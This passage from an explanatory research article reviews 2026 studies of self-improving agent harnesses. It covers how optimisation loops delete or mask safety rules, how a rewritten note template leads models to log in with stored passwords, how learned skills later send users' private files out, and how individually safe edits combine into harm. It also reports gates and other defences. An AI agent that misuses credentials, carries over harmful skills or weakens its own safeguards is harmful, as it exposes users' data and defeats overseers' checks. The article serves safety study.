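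This swap is a severe test because Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few people would choose it for this work. Two stronger models misused credentials in at most 5% of runs with the same harness. But Qwen3-30B's misuse of credentials depended on the safeguards. Across the final harnesses from the DeepSeek loops, it misused credentials in 2 of 200 runs when the owner labels and at least one other safeguard remained, and in 89 of 200 when the labels were gone.

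An edit can also create this risk without touching a safeguard. In one experiment, So and colleagues ran the prompt optimiser GEPA three times on the AppWorld harness and scored it on task success alone. All three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word. But in two of them, GEPA had rewritten the note template so that each note included an instruction to log in with the stored password. DeepSeek still followed the rules and caused no harm. Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one of these harnesses and 5 of 40 with the other. These are too few cases to estimate a rate, but a static check for missing or altered safety rules would have passed both harnesses.

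### Protecting the safeguards

The simplest remedy So and colleagues tested was making the safety text read-only. With this change, the final harnesses from four loops with free rewriting solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks on average, compared with 40.0% for the original. They caused no harm with DeepSeek and harm in 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B. Most of the possible improvement therefore didn't require weaker safeguards. The proposer could still undermine a safety rule by editing other parts of the harness, as when it added a tip that discouraged extra account checks.

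Freezing also worked in OpsSim with three steps per task. When only the instruction to ask the owner was read-only, all six loops stayed protected, but task success was about five points lower. Someone still has to know which text to freeze, and that may change with the model.

The second remedy tests what would happen if a safeguard failed. The gate removes the candidate's safeguards one at a time, runs each reduced harness on 30 trap tasks, and accepts the edit only if every reduced harness stays within the harm limit. In AppWorld, this kept all six loops protected with no loss of task success. With Qwen3-30B, the final harnesses caused harm in 3.7% of runs, compared with 47.9% for harnesses from greedy loops. But the 30-task checks are noisy, and four of the six harnesses still fell to a margin of one.

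The same gate protected all six loops in three-step OpsSim, but task success was 35 points lower than in the greedy loops because the gate kept three of the safeguards that used up steps. The gate also tests whole safeguards, not their wording, and it let the proposer weaken the password rule in all three loops with free rewriting.

So and colleagues recommend a fresh audit after any change of model. When they ran the checks on Qwen3-30B during the loop, with each safeguard removed, the gate accepted no deletions. Testing this way protects against a swap to that model, but the operator has to know in advance which model to test.

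They are unusually open about their failed predictions. Of the 177 predictions they registered, most before seeing related results, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 partly held and 6 could not be scored. They had expected deletions in AppWorld to pass because the deletions raised task success, but this effect didn't replicate. They arrived at chance as the explanation only afterwards. They had also expected audits within each batch to protect harnesses whose safeguards didn't overlap, but those audits failed in five of six loops. Seven of the 14 tests behind the main claims held.

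None of those seven misses reverses a main claim, and the mechanism follows from simple arithmetic. It is much less certain how often the mechanism matters in practice. The study covers one kind of harm in each of two simulated environments. In three other environments, deleting the written safeguards had little or no effect because strong models mostly avoided the harm without them.

### Harmful procedures saved as skills

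A loop can also learn a harmful procedure as part of a useful one. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Git, a tool for tracking versions of code. A user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address and to save it as the standard setup. The loop turns the session into a skill. Later, somebody asks only for the standard Git scripts, and the agent follows the skill and sends out that person's private files.

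Mao and colleagues built 25 sequences of 21 tasks to measure this. Each sequence alternates three blocks of three malicious tasks with three blocks of related harmless ones, and the loop updates its skills after each block. The last three tasks are harmless and run in a new session, where only the saved skills carry over. They paired four agents, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7, with methods for learning skills, and tested 21 combinations.

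All 21 combinations produced unsafe skills. In the new session, the agent retrieved one of these skills in 19 combinations and caused harm in 15. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, so most of the harm came from what the loops had learned from malicious tasks. Learning also raised success on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, so a verifier that measured only usefulness would often have approved the result.

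The methods differ in which experiences they learn from. The table shows how often harmless tasks in new sessions ended in harm for two of the agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw.

| Method | What it learns from | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 0% | 1.3% |
| EvoSkill | Failed tasks | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| AutoSkill | All tasks | 16.0% | 14.7% |
| SkillsVote | Successful tasks | 18.7% | 2.7% |
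| SkillClaw | All tasks | 0% | 1.3% |
| SkillOpt | Scored tasks, with a validation gate | 0% | 0% |

Mao and colleagues defined success on malicious tasks as completing the harmful request. EvoSkill therefore treated a refusal as a failure that needed correcting, which may be why it carried over so much harm. They gave SkillOpt's validation gate the same definition, so the gate, working as designed, could accept an edit that made the agent better at a harmful task.

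Yet SkillOpt carried no harm into the new session on any of the four agents, according to the study's main judge. The study didn't run SkillOpt without its gate, so this result doesn't show that the gate prevented harm. The validation sets came from blocks of just three tasks, so the gate may have accepted few edits of any kind.

Mao and colleagues' own remedy, SafeEvolve, adds checks when the loop writes a skill and when the agent uses it. One model marks unsafe passages, and another deletes or narrows them without adding any text. The system later removes a skill if it repeatedly contributes to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, keeps a repaired skill only if it still works on a few harmless tasks. These are the results for OpenClaw, averaged over AutoSkill and EvoSkill:

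| Protection | Harm in the new session | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Removal of skills that aren't useful | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, a rule-based security tool | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Managing skills by their usefulness, without information about safety, achieved most of SafeEvolve's reduction in harm (13.3 points compared with 17.3), and the agent completed far more tasks. Each figure covers 150 tasks, so the last three protections differ by only one or two harmful cases. On these results, SecureClaw looks like a better compromise than either version of SafeEvolve.

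### Harm from combinations and small losses

Edits that are safe alone can also cause harm together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine) gives the example of a banking agent. One edit adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and another adds a bank account to those the group can access. Neither edit alone gives Bob access to that account, but together they do.

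On three benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues tested pairs of edits in which each edit was safe alone and preserved performance. The two edits together caused harm in 22 of 157 cases on the first benchmark, 2 of 11 on the second and 19 of 1,243 on the third. They also found 18 sets of three edits that were harmful only when all three were present. The rates vary so much with the choice of tasks and edits that one can infer little from them about how common the problem is in real loops.

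A gate that tests each edit on top of the earlier ones can reveal a harmful combination only if a test task uses the relevant parts together, for example if Bob tries to open that account. Twenty accepted edits form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, too many to write a test for each. Zhang and colleagues instead check combinations just before the agent takes an action that depends on them. This required a safety check on 20% to 34% of actions and left a failure rate of at most 1.27%.

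Harm can also build up in steps too small for any single test to detect. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) studies this problem in code that a model refines repeatedly, but its evidence comes from 24 programming tasks and relies partly on a model's noisy reviews.

Suppose each of 20 accepted edits adds harm in another 1% of trap tasks, starting from none. If the gate compares each candidate only with the version just before it, an audit of four new trap tasks has about a 4% chance of revealing the added harm. The chance that all 20 edits pass is $0.99^{80}$, or about 45%, and the final agent would cause harm in 20% of trap tasks. If the gate instead compared each candidate with the original agent, it would almost certainly detect the growing harm before the twentieth edit, with no extra trap tasks. But it wouldn't reveal a masked deletion, which adds almost no harm until another safeguard fails or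 the model changes.
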